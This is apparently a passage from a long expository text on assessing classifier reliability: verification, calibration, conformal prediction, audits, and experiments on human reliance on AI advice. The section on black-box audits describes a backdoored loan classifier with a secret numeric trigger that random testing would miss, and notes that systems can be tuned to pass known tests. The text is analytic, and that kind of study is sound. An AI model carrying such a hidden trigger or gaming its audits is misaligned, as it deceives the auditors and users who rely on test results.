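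D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from the more familiar kind of shortcut. In one skin-cancer data set, doctors had drawn ink marks around lesions they thought were malignant. A classifier had to use the ink to get the best score on those data, so every copy trained for that score would have the same flaw. In an underspecified problem, a good solution scores as well as the bad ones, so it is partly luck which one the hospital gets.

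*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) extends the point to comparisons between models. According to the paper, if accuracy varies by only 1 percent from seed to seed, a claim that one medical-imaging method is better than another because it leads by 1 percent is very likely false, however large the test set. The lead has to exceed about 3 percent before anyone can be confident in the claim.

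Operators should run stress tests on the particular copy that will go into use, and run them again after retraining. Getting the test cases is difficult. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) reports a way to estimate how a change of scanner or in patients' sex would affect chest X-ray classifiers before any real images from the new setting are available. The estimates had the right direction for every change of scanner and for 83 percent of the changes in sex. However, the method can only estimate the effects of changes that somebody has thought to test.

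### Proving a property for every input in a region

Tests cover only the inputs that someone runs, while formal verification can prove a statement about every input in a stated region. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) gives the general form of such a statement: for all *x* in a region *X*, the output *f*(*x*) has a property ψ. A program called a verifier searches for a counterexample and either finds one, proves that none exists, or stops without an answer.

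The first valve network is small enough to verify by hand. Its score is ReLU(*x*₁ − *x*₂) + ReLU(*x*₂ − *x*₁). Suppose it reports a fault when the score is above 0.5. If the first valve's reading is between 0.9 and 1 and the second's is between 0 and 0.1, then *x*₁ − *x*₂ is between 0.8 and 1, so the first unit outputs at least 0.8. The second unit receives a negative number and outputs 0. The score is therefore at least 0.8, and the network reports a fault for all of the infinitely many pairs of readings in these ranges.

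This method, which passes a range of values from layer to layer, often gives bounds that are too loose. Suppose both readings lie between 0.7 and 1, a range in which the network should report no fault. Each difference is between −0.3 and 0.3, so each unit outputs at most 0.3, and the method gives an upper bound of 0.6 on the score. Ruling out a fault requires a bound below 0.5. The bound is loose because the method does not account for the fact that the two units can never be active together. A verifier can account for this by splitting the problem into two cases. If *x*₁ is at least *x*₂, the second unit is off and the score is at most 0.3. Otherwise, the first unit is off and the same bound holds. This proves that the network reports no fault for any readings in this range.

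Each unit that may be on or off can double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce a billion cases. Verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete in general. The leading verifiers reduce the number of cases by tracking how each unit depends on the original inputs, and they check thousands of cases in parallel on graphics processors. The processors' memory then becomes a limit. A single layer of 262,144 units with 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone.

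*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the problems that current verifiers attempt. The smaller ones include ACAS Xu, a set of 45 networks with 300 units each that advise pilots how to turn to avoid a collision. The first attempts to verify their properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. The competition now allows 116 seconds per property. The largest network, VGG-16, is an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some of its tasks vary a single pixel, and others vary all 150,528 input values.

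Verifiers attempt networks of these sizes, but size alone doesn't show how hard a task is. The competition's transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of small pictures correctly, and the tasks allow each colour value to change by at most one step in 255. Vorobyov and Ilyushin completed a proof for an image classifier with 19 convolutional layers. A language model with 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is nearly 60 times the size of VGG-16. One competition problem concerns text, including requests for medical advice, but a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the proof covers only the small network that takes those numbers as input.

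A proof is more useful to an operator when she can recognize the region of inputs it covers. ACAS Xu has five inputs, which describe the positions and movements of two aircraft, so a region can be a real situation, such as an intruder approaching from the left. Nobody can write down the region "all X-rays of patients with pneumonia", so researchers usually prove local robustness, which means that the classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. This does not show that the answer is right, or that it would stay the same with a new scanner, which may change every pixel by more than the proof allows. Verifiers do well when distance is measured by the largest change to any pixel, but Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, call it an open challenge to get tight results for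 large networks when distance is measured by the sum of squared changes across all pixels.

Ordinary accuracy also does not show how locally robust a network is. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, trained ten small networks to read handwritten digits, changing only the random seed. Their accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points. When Le and Cao ran a verifier on 100 images per network, the share it could prove robust averaged 54 percent, with a standard deviation of 29 percentage points across networks. The verifier had five minutes for each image, so some low-scoring networks may be hard to verify rather than fragile. Even so, a certificate for one network is clearly little evidence about another trained with a different seed.

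Proofs can also be wrong, partly because computers round numbers. Le and Cao cite a set of test problems designed to expose rounding errors, and 3 percent of verifiers' verdicts on them were incorrect. The competition awards 10 points for a correct verdict and deducts 150 for an incorrect one. A harder objection to answer, which Littlewood and Strigini raised in 1993, is that a proof concerns a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the real surroundings may differ. In 2011 they noted that nobody was collecting figures on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

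### Whether a good record is enough

Some philosophers think that a well-tested system needs no explanation. Alex London defends this view in medicine in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and they still do not know exactly how lithium steadies mood. London argues that medical theories are often mistaken or incomplete, so careful evidence that a treatment works is worth more than a plausible explanation of why it works. The discredited story about bacteria eating glucose, which helped medical students remember a sound rule, fits his argument.

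Juan Durán and Nico Formanek (2018) give a more general version in *Grounds for Trust*. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a person may justifiably believe a result without following the process behind it, if that process gives trustworthy results most of the time. Besides past success, they ask for tests of the system against known results, agreement between different models, and the judgement of experts.

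The comparison with drugs supports relying on opaque systems, but it also shows how much evidence that requires. Drug trials measure what happens to patients, whereas most tests of classifiers measure agreement with labels. A classifier may also change with every update, unlike the compound in a tablet, and scanners, record-keeping and the mix of patients may vary more between towns than the human body does. Even drugs sometimes fail in groups that the trials left out, so regulators approve them for stated uses and keep collecting reports of harm. A classifier with a trial, a stated use and continued monitoring would have support similar to aspirin's, which is much stronger evidence than high accuracy on held-out data from one hospital.

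Doboszewski and Elder (2026), in *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging*, defend reliabilism in a case where nobody can look up the right answer. Astronomers combine signals from radio telescopes around the world, but the data are so sparse that many different images fit them. Doboszewski and Elder argue that astronomers can trust an opaque learned method there without an explanation, provided that other methods independently check its results. They also warn that some learned methods rely on simulations of hot gas around black holes. The simulations for the black hole at the centre of our galaxy are themselves opaque, so their faults could pass into the results. The condition about independent checks matters for operators too, because a doctor may be able to check a result by ordering a biopsy, while an official who sees only the claimant's letter may have no such check.

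Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, adds that human experts are opaque too. A neuroradiologist who diagnoses Alzheimer's disease can point to plaques on the scan, describe her training and cite her record, but she cannot be sure that these plaques alone led her to the diagnosis. Peters argues that people who trust her on that basis cannot demand complete transparency from a machine. He is replying to Inkeri Koskinen, who holds that someone must be able to explain the criteria behind individual classifications because those criteria can involve choices about values. Peters does not think reliability is enough, and also asks for monitoring, the involvement of scientific experts, and post-hoc explanations that are sufficiently faithful.

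His comparison is a good argument against demanding complete transparency. It is less reassuring about track records, because radiologists differ in their weaknesses, while many hospitals may run the same classifier, and any blind spot in it would affect them all at once.

The main objection to relying on a system's record is that the record doesn't show when the system will depart from it. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes a detailed case of this kind about the limits of audits in which outsiders can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. There are far too many possible inputs to try them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter, and they often miss failures that typical test sets don't contain. They can't test a model separately from the filters around it. A system may pass a statistical test for discrimination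 and still reason in a biased way. A developer who knows the tests can also adjust the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

A backdoor, a hidden response to a secret trigger, shows how this objection relates to the rule of three. Suppose a loan classifier approves any application that contains a certain ten-digit number. A random ten-digit number matches it one time in 10 billion, so 3 million random tests would probably miss it. If those tests found no errors, they would correctly support the claim that fewer than 1 in a million ordinary applications get a wrong answer. But a fraudster who knows the number can get a wrong answer every time, because the rule only limits how often errors occur among cases drawn at random.

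Casper and colleagues want auditors to have two further kinds of access. The first is to the weights and activations, which would let auditors use the slope of the score to search for failures, or retrain the system slightly to bring out abilities it normally doesn't show. The second is to the training data, documents and internal test results, which would let them trace a problem to its source. Methods for reading weights and activations are still partial, so they can reveal a fault but seldom rule one out. The data and documents may often be more useful. An auditor of the chest X-ray networks that relied on side markers would have had good reason to suspect a shortcut before examining the weights, after learning that the positive and negative images came from different sources.

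*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should at least test the system's outputs. Such tests work on any kind of system, are easy to repeat, and accurately reflect how the system behaves in practice. An explanation, by contrast, can misdescribe a classifier. But the test results are only a reliable guide to the classifier's behavior on inputs like the ones the auditor tried.

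An explanation can help predict when a classifier's past accuracy will stop being a reliable guide, since it may expose a shortcut like the side markers. Operators can also keep checking the classifier's outputs, which requires no explanation but takes time. Suppose a new scanner raises a classifier's error rate from 1 percent to 5 percent. By the rule of three, a hospital would have to check about 60 cases to be 95 percent sure of seeing even one error at the new rate. If it confirms ten diagnoses a month, that would take six months, and one error would not be enough to show that the error rate had changed.

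## What can be said about a single output

A hospital that has tested a classifier knows how often it errs over thousands of scans, but a doctor has to act on one output at a time. The hospital can tell the doctor several useful things about that output without knowing how the classifier works. All of them describe what happened with earlier outputs of the same kind, so they depend heavily on which earlier outputs count as the same kind.

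### What an alarm means

Suppose a classifier screens scans for tumours. Its sensitivity, the share of tumours it flags, is 90 percent. Its specificity, the share of healthy scans it leaves alone, is 95 percent. It is tempting to conclude that an alarm is right at least 90 percent of the time, but that depends on the base rate, the share of all scans that show a tumour. For 10,000 scans the counts are:

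| | Tumour in 1 scan in 100 | Tumour in 1 scan in 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Tumours flagged | 90 of 100 | 900 of 1,000 |
| Healthy scans flagged | 495 of 9,900 | 450 of 9,000 |
| Alarms that are right | 90 of 585 (15%) | 900 of 1,350 (67%) |
| Unflagged scans with a tumour | 10 of 9,415 (0.1%) | 100 of 8,650 (1.2%) |

Statisticians call the share of alarms that are right the positive predictive value. The same classifier has a value of 15 percent in a screening programme and 67 percent in a clinic for patients with symptoms. A short formula gives the result for any base rate:

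odds after an alarm = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

Here the multiplier is 0.90 / 0.05, or 18. Odds of 1 to 99 become 18 to 99, and odds of 1 to 9 become 18 to 9, or 2 to 1.

A supplier can't state the predictive value in a manual, because it depends on who gets scanned. Sensitivity can change too, since a clinic for patients with symptoms may see larger tumours that are easier to detect. The safest figure comes from following up the hospital's own alarms. A doctor who knows that 15 alarms in 100 are right has a good reason to order another test, but not to operate.

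### Why a score is not a probability

An alarm also discards information, because a scan just over the threshold and one far beyond it look the same to the doctor. Reporting the score would help if it were a probability. Many networks do output numbers that look like probabilities. They use the softmax function, which turns the scores *s*₁ to *s*ₖ into

*p*ⱼ = *e*^*s*ⱼ / (*e*^*s*₁ + … + *e*^*s*ₖ)

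These numbers are positive and add up to 1 whatever the scores are. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 67, 24 and 9 percent. Doubling the scores to 4, 2 and 0 gives 87, 12 and 2 percent. The ranking of the classes is the same, so the classifier is exactly as accurate as before, but it now looks much more certain.

Training tends to push scores toward the extremes. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) explains that a network that already classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce its training loss by making its probabilities more extreme. In one of the paper's runs, the network's error rate on test images fell from 29 to 27 percent while its probabilities were getting worse.

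A classifier is calibrated if, of the cases to which it gives 80 percent, about 80 percent are right. To measure how far it falls short, one sorts test cases into bins by stated confidence and computes

calibration error = Σ (share of cases in the bin) × |accuracy in the bin − average confidence in the bin|

The table shows 1,000 imaginary test cases for a classifier with two classes:

| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct | Confidence after recalibration |
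|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 600 | 510 (85%) | 85% |
| 80% | 300 | 210 (70%) | 69% |
| 60% | 100 | 55 (55%) | 56% |

The calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 × 5, or 9.5 percentage points. One remedy is to report 85 percent whenever the classifier gives 95 percent. The last column shows another, temperature scaling, which divides every score by the same number before applying softmax. Dividing by 1.7 reduces the calibration error to about 0.3 points. The division never changes which class scores highest, so accuracy stays the same. The hospital should check the result on further cases, because it chose 1.7 to fit these.

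Guo and colleagues tested calibration methods on 19 combinations of network and data set. A 110-layer network trained to sort small pictures into 100 classes had a calibration error of 16.5 percent, while a five-layer design from the 1990s had an error of 4.9 percent. Temperature scaling, which adjusts a single number, reduced the larger network's error to 1.3 percent. A more flexible method that adjusted thousands of numbers raised it to 25.5 percent because it fitted the quirks of the held-out cases used to tune it.

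These results assume that later cases resemble the held-out ones. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier findings that both accuracy and calibration get worse under distribution shift. A change in the base rate alone can make a classifier's probabilities wrong. Suppose a classifier is calibrated in a clinic where 1 patient in 10 has the disease, and it gives one scan a 50 percent probability of disease. In a screening programme where 1 person in 100 has the disease, the prior odds are 11 times lower. If the disease looks the same in both places, the correct probability for the same scan is about 8 percent.

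A program can also be calibrated without being useful. If 1 scan in 100 shows a tumour, a program that outputs "1 percent" for every scan is perfectly calibrated, but the doctor learns nothing from it about her particular patient.

### Confidence that language models state in words

A language model can state its confidence in an answer, which gives an official who can't see its scores some indication of whether the answer is reliable. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88 percent confidence and were right 79 percent of the time. They were most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, as people often are.

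One of the question sets gave the models only a person's sex and current age, and asked them to guess the person's age at death and estimate the chance that the guess would fall within a certain number of years. The true probabilities come from American life tables. When the guess had to be within one year, the models estimated a 34 percent chance of success on average, but the actual chance was 10 percent. Over the whole set, the average calibration error was 4 points for five models marketed as reasoning models and 15 points for six ordinary chat models. All of these models are now at least a generation old.

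ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 somewhat newer models 200 multiple-choice questions, a quarter of which nobody could answer without having been in a particular place. They used the Brier score, the average of (stated probability − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Random guessing with an honest 25 percent confidence scores 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that.

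That comparison is harsher than it looks, because the Brier score penalises uncertainty even when it is justified. A model that is right half the time and always gives 50 percent confidence is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.25. That is the highest expected score for a calibrated model, so Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's 0.367 does show serious miscalibration. Nearly all its answers had a confidence either near 25 percent or above 80 percent.

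Recalibration works on stated confidence as it does on any other score, and the hard-easy pattern suggests doing it separately for each task. But it can't separate right answers from wrong ones when the model gives both the same confidence. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, report near-maximum confidence more than 90 percent of the time, whether they are right or wrong. An official could learn that "99 percent" from such a model means 70 percent, but she would then have the same 70 percent for most of its answers.

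The model may still contain information about how likely its answer is to be right. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple readout of the activations gives a well-calibrated estimate of this likelihood, and that the estimate is almost unrelated to the confidence the model states. Steering the stated confidence to match the internal estimate greatly reduced the calibration error. Operators would need their supplier to do this.

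### A list of answers with a guarantee

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and others developed in the 1990s, replaces the single answer with a list that contains the correct one at a chosen rate. The version that Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe first works as follows for an error allowance of 10 percent:

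1. Set aside 99 cases with confirmed diagnoses that played no part in training.
2. For each case, take the probability that the classifier gave to the *correct* diagnosis and subtract it from 1. If it gave the correct diagnosis 95 percent, the result is 0.05. Large results mean bad misjudgements.
3. Sort the 99 results and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The position is (99 + 1) × 0.9. Suppose the cut-off is 0.85.
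4. For a new scan, list every class whose result would be at or below 0.85, meaning every class with a probability of at least 15 percent.

If the classifier gives a new scan 55 percent for pneumonia, 25 for bronchitis, 12 for a tumour and 8 for no disease, the list is "pneumonia or bronchitis".

The list is guaranteed to contain the correct diagnosis with a probability of at least 90 percent. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the 99 others, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the cases are ranked by how badly the classifier misjudged them, from least to most. The correct diagnosis is on the list whenever the new case falls in the first 90 places, so the chance is 90 in 100.

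The argument assumes nothing about the classifier, so the guarantee holds even for a poor one, but the lists then grow long and may include every class. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026) describes the method as building on a model that already predicts well, rather than solving the prediction problem from scratch.

It does assume exchangeability, meaning that the 100 cases were equally likely to arrive in any order. A new scanner breaks this assumption, and the doctor's own habits can too. If the hospital calibrated on all its scans but she consults the system only when a scan puzzles her, her cases are harder than the calibration cases and the 90 percent does not apply to them.

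The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of 99 cases the hospital might have drawn. Once the hospital has fixed its cut-off, the long-run rate is fixed too, and may be above or below 90 percent. Across different draws of 99 cases, that rate has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. Angelopoulos and Bates note that with 1,000 cases the rate will usually lie between 88 and 92 percent, and they recommend using roughly that many.

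### Ninety percent overall, less for some

An overall rate of 90 percent can hide large differences between groups of patients. If the lists contain the correct diagnosis for 95 percent of patients in a group that makes up four-fifths of the total, and for 70 percent of the rest, the overall rate is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70 = 90 percent. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives a starker example, in which a doctor's forecasts are right for 95 percent of patients overall but never for those under 25.

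The rate can also vary with the length of the list. Suppose 600 of 1,000 patients get a list with one diagnosis, which is right for 510 of them, and the other 400 get a longer list, which contains the right diagnosis for 390. The overall rate is again 90 percent, but a doctor who sees a single diagnosis should expect it to be right only 85 percent of the time. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking the rate for each list length as well as for each group.

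A patient would like the guarantee to hold for her own scan. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) proves that no useful method can promise this without further assumptions. Suppose a method guarantees 90 percent for every individual input, whatever process generates the data. Then for almost any input that has no chance of recurring exactly, every possible class must have at least a 90 percent chance of appearing on the list. With ten classes, the lists would contain at least nine on average.

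The reason is that the records contain no second copy of this exact scan, so they cannot rule out that such scans belong to a class that similar scans don't suggest. A method that has to work for every possible process must therefore allow for every class. The theorem still allows methods that assume more, for instance that the chance of disease changes smoothly from one scan to similar ones, but someone then has to defend the assumption.

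Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker promise was possible, such as 95 percent for every subgroup that contains at least a tenth of the patients. A crude way to keep this promise is to raise the overall rate to 99.5 percent. If more than 5 percent of the forecasts for a tenth of the patients were wrong, those errors alone would exceed the 0.5 percent allowed. Barber and colleagues proved that, for forecasts of a quantity such as blood pressure, no method can do essentially better than this, so the forecasts have to be very wide.

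The promise becomes feasible when the hospital names the groups in advance. It can sort the calibration cases by age band, for example, and find a separate cut-off for each band. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) includes guarantees per group and per class among the partial ways around the theorem. Each group needs its own confirmed cases. A 90 percent rate requires at least nine, because with eight the cut-off would have to be the ninth smallest of eight numbers, which doesn't exist. Far more than nine are desirable. A patient who is young, pregnant and scanned on a new machine may belong to a group with no confirmed cases.

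Per-class guarantees matter most for rare diseases. If 1 patient in 100 has a tumour, a system could leave "tumour" off every list and still list the correct diagnosis for 90 percent of patients overall. Calibrating separately on confirmed tumour cases ensures that the list includes "tumour" for at least 90 percent of the patients who have one.

### Declining to answer

A classifier can also abstain, passing a case to a person when its confidence is too low. In the table of 1,000 cases, the classifier was right on 77.5 percent. If it had answered only the 600 cases where it was most confident, it would have been right on 85 percent of them and passed the other 400 to a person.

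The limit should depend on how serious a mistake is compared with the burden of a second opinion, and calculating it requires calibrated confidence. Suppose operators would accept up to ten second opinions to avoid one mistake. The classifier should then abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 1 in 10. If it used its raw confidence, it would keep the 600 cases marked 95 percent and get 90 of them wrong, which is equivalent to 900 second opinions. After recalibration, those cases are marked 85 percent, so it would pass them all on, which requires only 600.

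Referring a classifier's low-confidence cases to a person for a second opinion assumes that the person will get them right. The cases on which the classifier abstains are unusually hard, and its low confidence does not show that a person will find them any easier.

Abstention is harder to interpret in language models. Some of the models that ffrench-Constant and colleagues tested refused to recall particular words from well-known books, mostly because of copyright rather than uncertainty. Whether a model answers is therefore not a clear sign of whether it knows the answer. The same researchers cite AbstentionBench, a 2025 test of whether models decline unanswerable questions, which showed that training a model to reason can make it worse at declining. On the researchers' own unanswerable questions, however, the better models lowered their stated confidence to 25 percent.

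### Inputs unlike the training data

Operators cannot rely on low confidence to flag an input unlike anything in the training data. Softmax divides 100 percent among the classes it was given, so a network trained to distinguish four lung conditions will label even a photograph of a dog as one of them, possibly with high confidence.

Christopher Bishop's 1994 paper *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* identifies novel inputs as an important source of error once a network is in routine use. It investigates how the novelty of an input relates to the reliability of the network's output, and proposes a way to measure novelty. *Probabilistic Anomaly Detection in Dynamic Systems*, by Smyth at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, covers a related problem in classifiers that diagnose equipment faults. Engineers rarely have examples of every fault, so such a classifier needs some way to recognise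 a fault that nobody has listed.

The distance from a new case to the nearest training cases is a simple measure of novelty. A hospital can use it to issue warnings, by the same ranking argument as before. It measures the distance for 99 ordinary scans and issues a warning when the new scan is among the five most distant of all 100. Ordinary scans will then trigger the warning at most 5 percent of the time.

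That controls false warnings but doesn't show how many strange scans the system will catch. To find out, the hospital has to test the system on scans already known to be strange, but the next strange scan may be strange in another way. Base rates matter here too. If 1 scan in 100 is unfamiliar and the system catches 90 percent of those, only 15 percent of its warnings will be right, the same figure as for the tumours.

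Distance from the training data can also be misleading, because a scan with an unusual border may be far from that data but easy to diagnose, while a patient whose disease has a new cause may have a scan that looks entirely ordinary. Disagreement among several trained copies of the classifier is another warning sign. The copies that D'Amour and colleagues trained disagreed far more often about objects in unusual settings than about ordinary photographs. But if all the copies have learned the same shortcut, they will give the same wrong answer.

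NASA tried a warning of this kind in flight control in the mid-2000s. Its research aircraft, a modified F-15, had a neural network that learned during flight to correct the controls after damage. The network produced a continuous correction instead of a class. In *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, Gupta and Schumann describe a monitor that uses the network's weights and training history to calculate a band around each correction. The band should contain the true value with 95 percent probability. In simulated flights it was narrow when the aircraft was intact and much wider after a control surface jammed. It became very wide in one case where the damage brought the aircraft close to instability.

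Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a failure of the canards, small control surfaces in front of the wings. The band widened at the failure and narrowed again as the network adapted. *Performance Monitoring and Assessment of Neuro-Adaptive Controllers for Aerospace Applications*, by the same group, explains that the information was meant for whoever plans the flight, which on this aircraft was the pilot. The pilot could have understood that a wide band meant an unreliable correction without knowing anything about the weights.

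The simulations show that the band responds to damage, but a count of how often the true value fell inside it would be stronger evidence. The 95 percent figure also rests on the assumption that the errors follow a normal distribution. Jacklin, Schumann and colleagues add in *Development of Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools* that the monitor does not show whether the network has reached the best solution or only a mediocre one. A narrow band may therefore mean only that the network has stopped changing.

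### A specimen message

A hospital can combine these statements in a message that makes no claim about the classifier's inner workings. The message should refer to "flagged scans", not "your patient's chance", because the doctor may have other information about the patient. If the patient has smoked for forty years, for example, a tumour would be more likely than the 15 percent average for flagged scans. But the doctor can't simply add the smoking risk to that figure, because the scan may already show the effects of smoking. The message also gives no reason for the flag, since the evidence behind the message wouldn't support one. Experiments are needed to find out whether doctors make better decisions with such a message.

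The left column of the table, read from top to bottom, is the message:

| Sentence | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The system has flagged this scan for a possible tumour. | The output, and a record of which version of the system produced it |
| Of the last 585 scans it flagged here, 90 showed a tumour, or about 15 in 100. | A confirmed diagnosis for every flagged scan, including those that looked harmless; with 585 scans, the margin of error is about 3 points either way |
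| The possible findings are a tumour, scarring or an infection, and for flagged scans such lists include the right finding about 9 times in 10. | Conformal calibration on flagged scans alone, with at least 99 confirmed findings and preferably closer to 1,000 |
| Our check for unusual scans gave no warning. | A novelty measure with a cut-off based on ordinary scans, and a trial on strange ones to find out how many it misses |
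| We have too few confirmed cases to give separate figures for patients under 40. | A count of confirmed cases in each age group |
| We last checked these figures in October, and the scanner and software have not changed since. | A dated check on recent cases, and a log of changes to the equipment and the system |

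## Experiments on how operators use what they are told

A doctor can make poor use of the specimen message even if the hospital has good evidence for every sentence in it. She might dismiss a flag that is right 15 times in 100, or trust it too much. Researchers have run many experiments on how people use a classifier's output, its stated confidence and explanations of its output. None of the experiments described here tested a whole message of this kind, though some tested information close to one of its sentences.

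### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means following an output that is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting one that is right. To measure them, researchers have to include some wrong outputs and count how often people follow each kind. Overall accuracy can be misleading. Suppose a classifier with two classes is right in 80 of 100 cases, and an operator follows 70 percent of its outputs, whether they are right or wrong. Explanations then persuade her to follow 90 percent:

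| | Follows 70% | Follows 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs followed, of 80 | 56 | 72 |
| Wrong outputs rejected, of 20 | 6 | 2 |
| Correct decisions, of 100 | 62 | 74 |

An experiment that measured only accuracy would show a gain of 12 points from the explanations, even though the operator now catches 2 mistakes instead of 6. She would have made 80 correct decisions by following every output. If the classifier had been right in only half the cases, the same change in her behaviour would not have affected her accuracy.

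*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reviews earlier studies in which explanations had made people more accurate. In nearly all of them, the classifier alone would have been more accurate than the people it assisted. In one study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 51 percent accuracy alone and 75 percent with help, while the classifier's own accuracy was 87 percent.

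### A readable formula whose mistakes people missed

Rudin's case for interpretable models suggests that people should catch more of a model's mistakes if they can see how it works. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people recruited on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay.

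In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York apartments. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. Most also saw a price predicted by a linear formula, which used either two of the facts or all eight. Some could read the formula's coefficients, while others saw only its prediction. The predictions were the same for everyone who got them. For each of 12 apartments, these people guessed what the formula would predict, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate.

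People who could read the two-variable formula were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than people who saw an eight-variable black box, although following it would have made their estimates more accurate. The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. People who could read the coefficients stayed closer to this prediction than people who could not. A second experiment, with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high, gave the same results.

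The other two experiments suggest why. In the third, people priced all the apartments before they heard about any model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some people saw a note that an apartment had an unusual combination of features. Among them, those who could see the formula corrected the model's mistakes about as well as those who could not. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the coefficients had overloaded people with information, so they did not notice that the apartment was unusual.

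The note resembles the line about unusual scans in the specimen message, so this experiment gives some support for including that line. The results are weaker evidence against interpretable models in general, because the participants had only a few minutes and some practice apartments to learn from, while the engineers on Rudin's electricity project had time to study a model and correct its data. But they do undermine the assumption that showing a model's workings beside each output will help an operator catch its mistakes.

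### Explanations that persuade

Bansal and colleagues designed their own experiments so that people could not do best by just following the classifier. They recruited 1,626 online workers for three tasks: judging whether beer reviews were positive, judging whether book reviews were positive, and answering logic questions from a law-school admission test. They chose cases on which the classifier was about as accurate as people working alone, and on the review tasks they paid a bonus to workers who exceeded that accuracy.

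On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82 percent of the time and the classifier 84 percent. People who saw the classifier's answer and confidence were right 89 percent of the time. When the interface also highlighted the words that had most influenced the answer, accuracy was not significantly different, at 88 percent. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on the other two tasks either.

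On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Poor explanations cannot be the whole reason, because an expert wrote the ones for the logic questions, including plausible arguments for the wrong answers.

Bansal and colleagues also tried showing people the evidence on both sides, as Hagras recommends for fuzzy rules, but only when the classifier was unsure. People agreed with it less often on those cases, as intended, but their final accuracy did not significantly improve. This may be because people who doubt the classifier still have to find the right answer themselves.

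*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports experiments with much the same pattern. People followed right predictions more often than wrong ones, especially when they saw no explanation. Explanations written by a language model led people to follow predictions more often, but much of the increase was on wrong predictions, and accuracy did not meaningfully change. The comparison of right and wrong predictions was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

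Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI system that combined photographs with technical specifications. Some participants could also see the system's separate prediction from each source. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the combined advice was right 75 percent of the time whether or not the two sources agreed. People followed the advice more when they saw that the sources agreed, but took no notice of disagreement. Written explanations made decisions more accurate by making people follow the advice more, but did not help them override its errors.

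It is reasonable to trust two sources more when they agree, since outside such an experiment agreement is often a sign of accuracy. The participants were wrong to assume, without evidence, that it was one here. A hospital that shows its doctors two separate assessments should therefore also tell them how often the system has been right when the assessments agreed and when they disagreed.

### Confidence scores, and deciding first

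Stated confidence seems to help people decide which outputs to follow. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Each worker made 40 predictions and could switch each one to the classifier's answer. Half the workers also saw how many times out of 10 the classifier was right about similar people. Those who saw this switched more often when the classifier's confidence was above 80 percent, while the others switched about equally often at every confidence level. The pattern held even in a version of the task where people had to decide whether to switch without seeing the classifier's answer.

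Their final predictions were no more accurate, though. People alone were right 65 percent of the time and the classifier 75 percent, and both did worse on the same cases. When the classifier was unsure, its users had no better answer. This is a problem for systems that refer their uncertain cases to people. Zhang and colleagues expect confidence scores to be more useful when people know things that the classifier does not. They told some participants that the classifier had no information about marital status, the most useful variable, but this made no significant difference to how often those participants switched.

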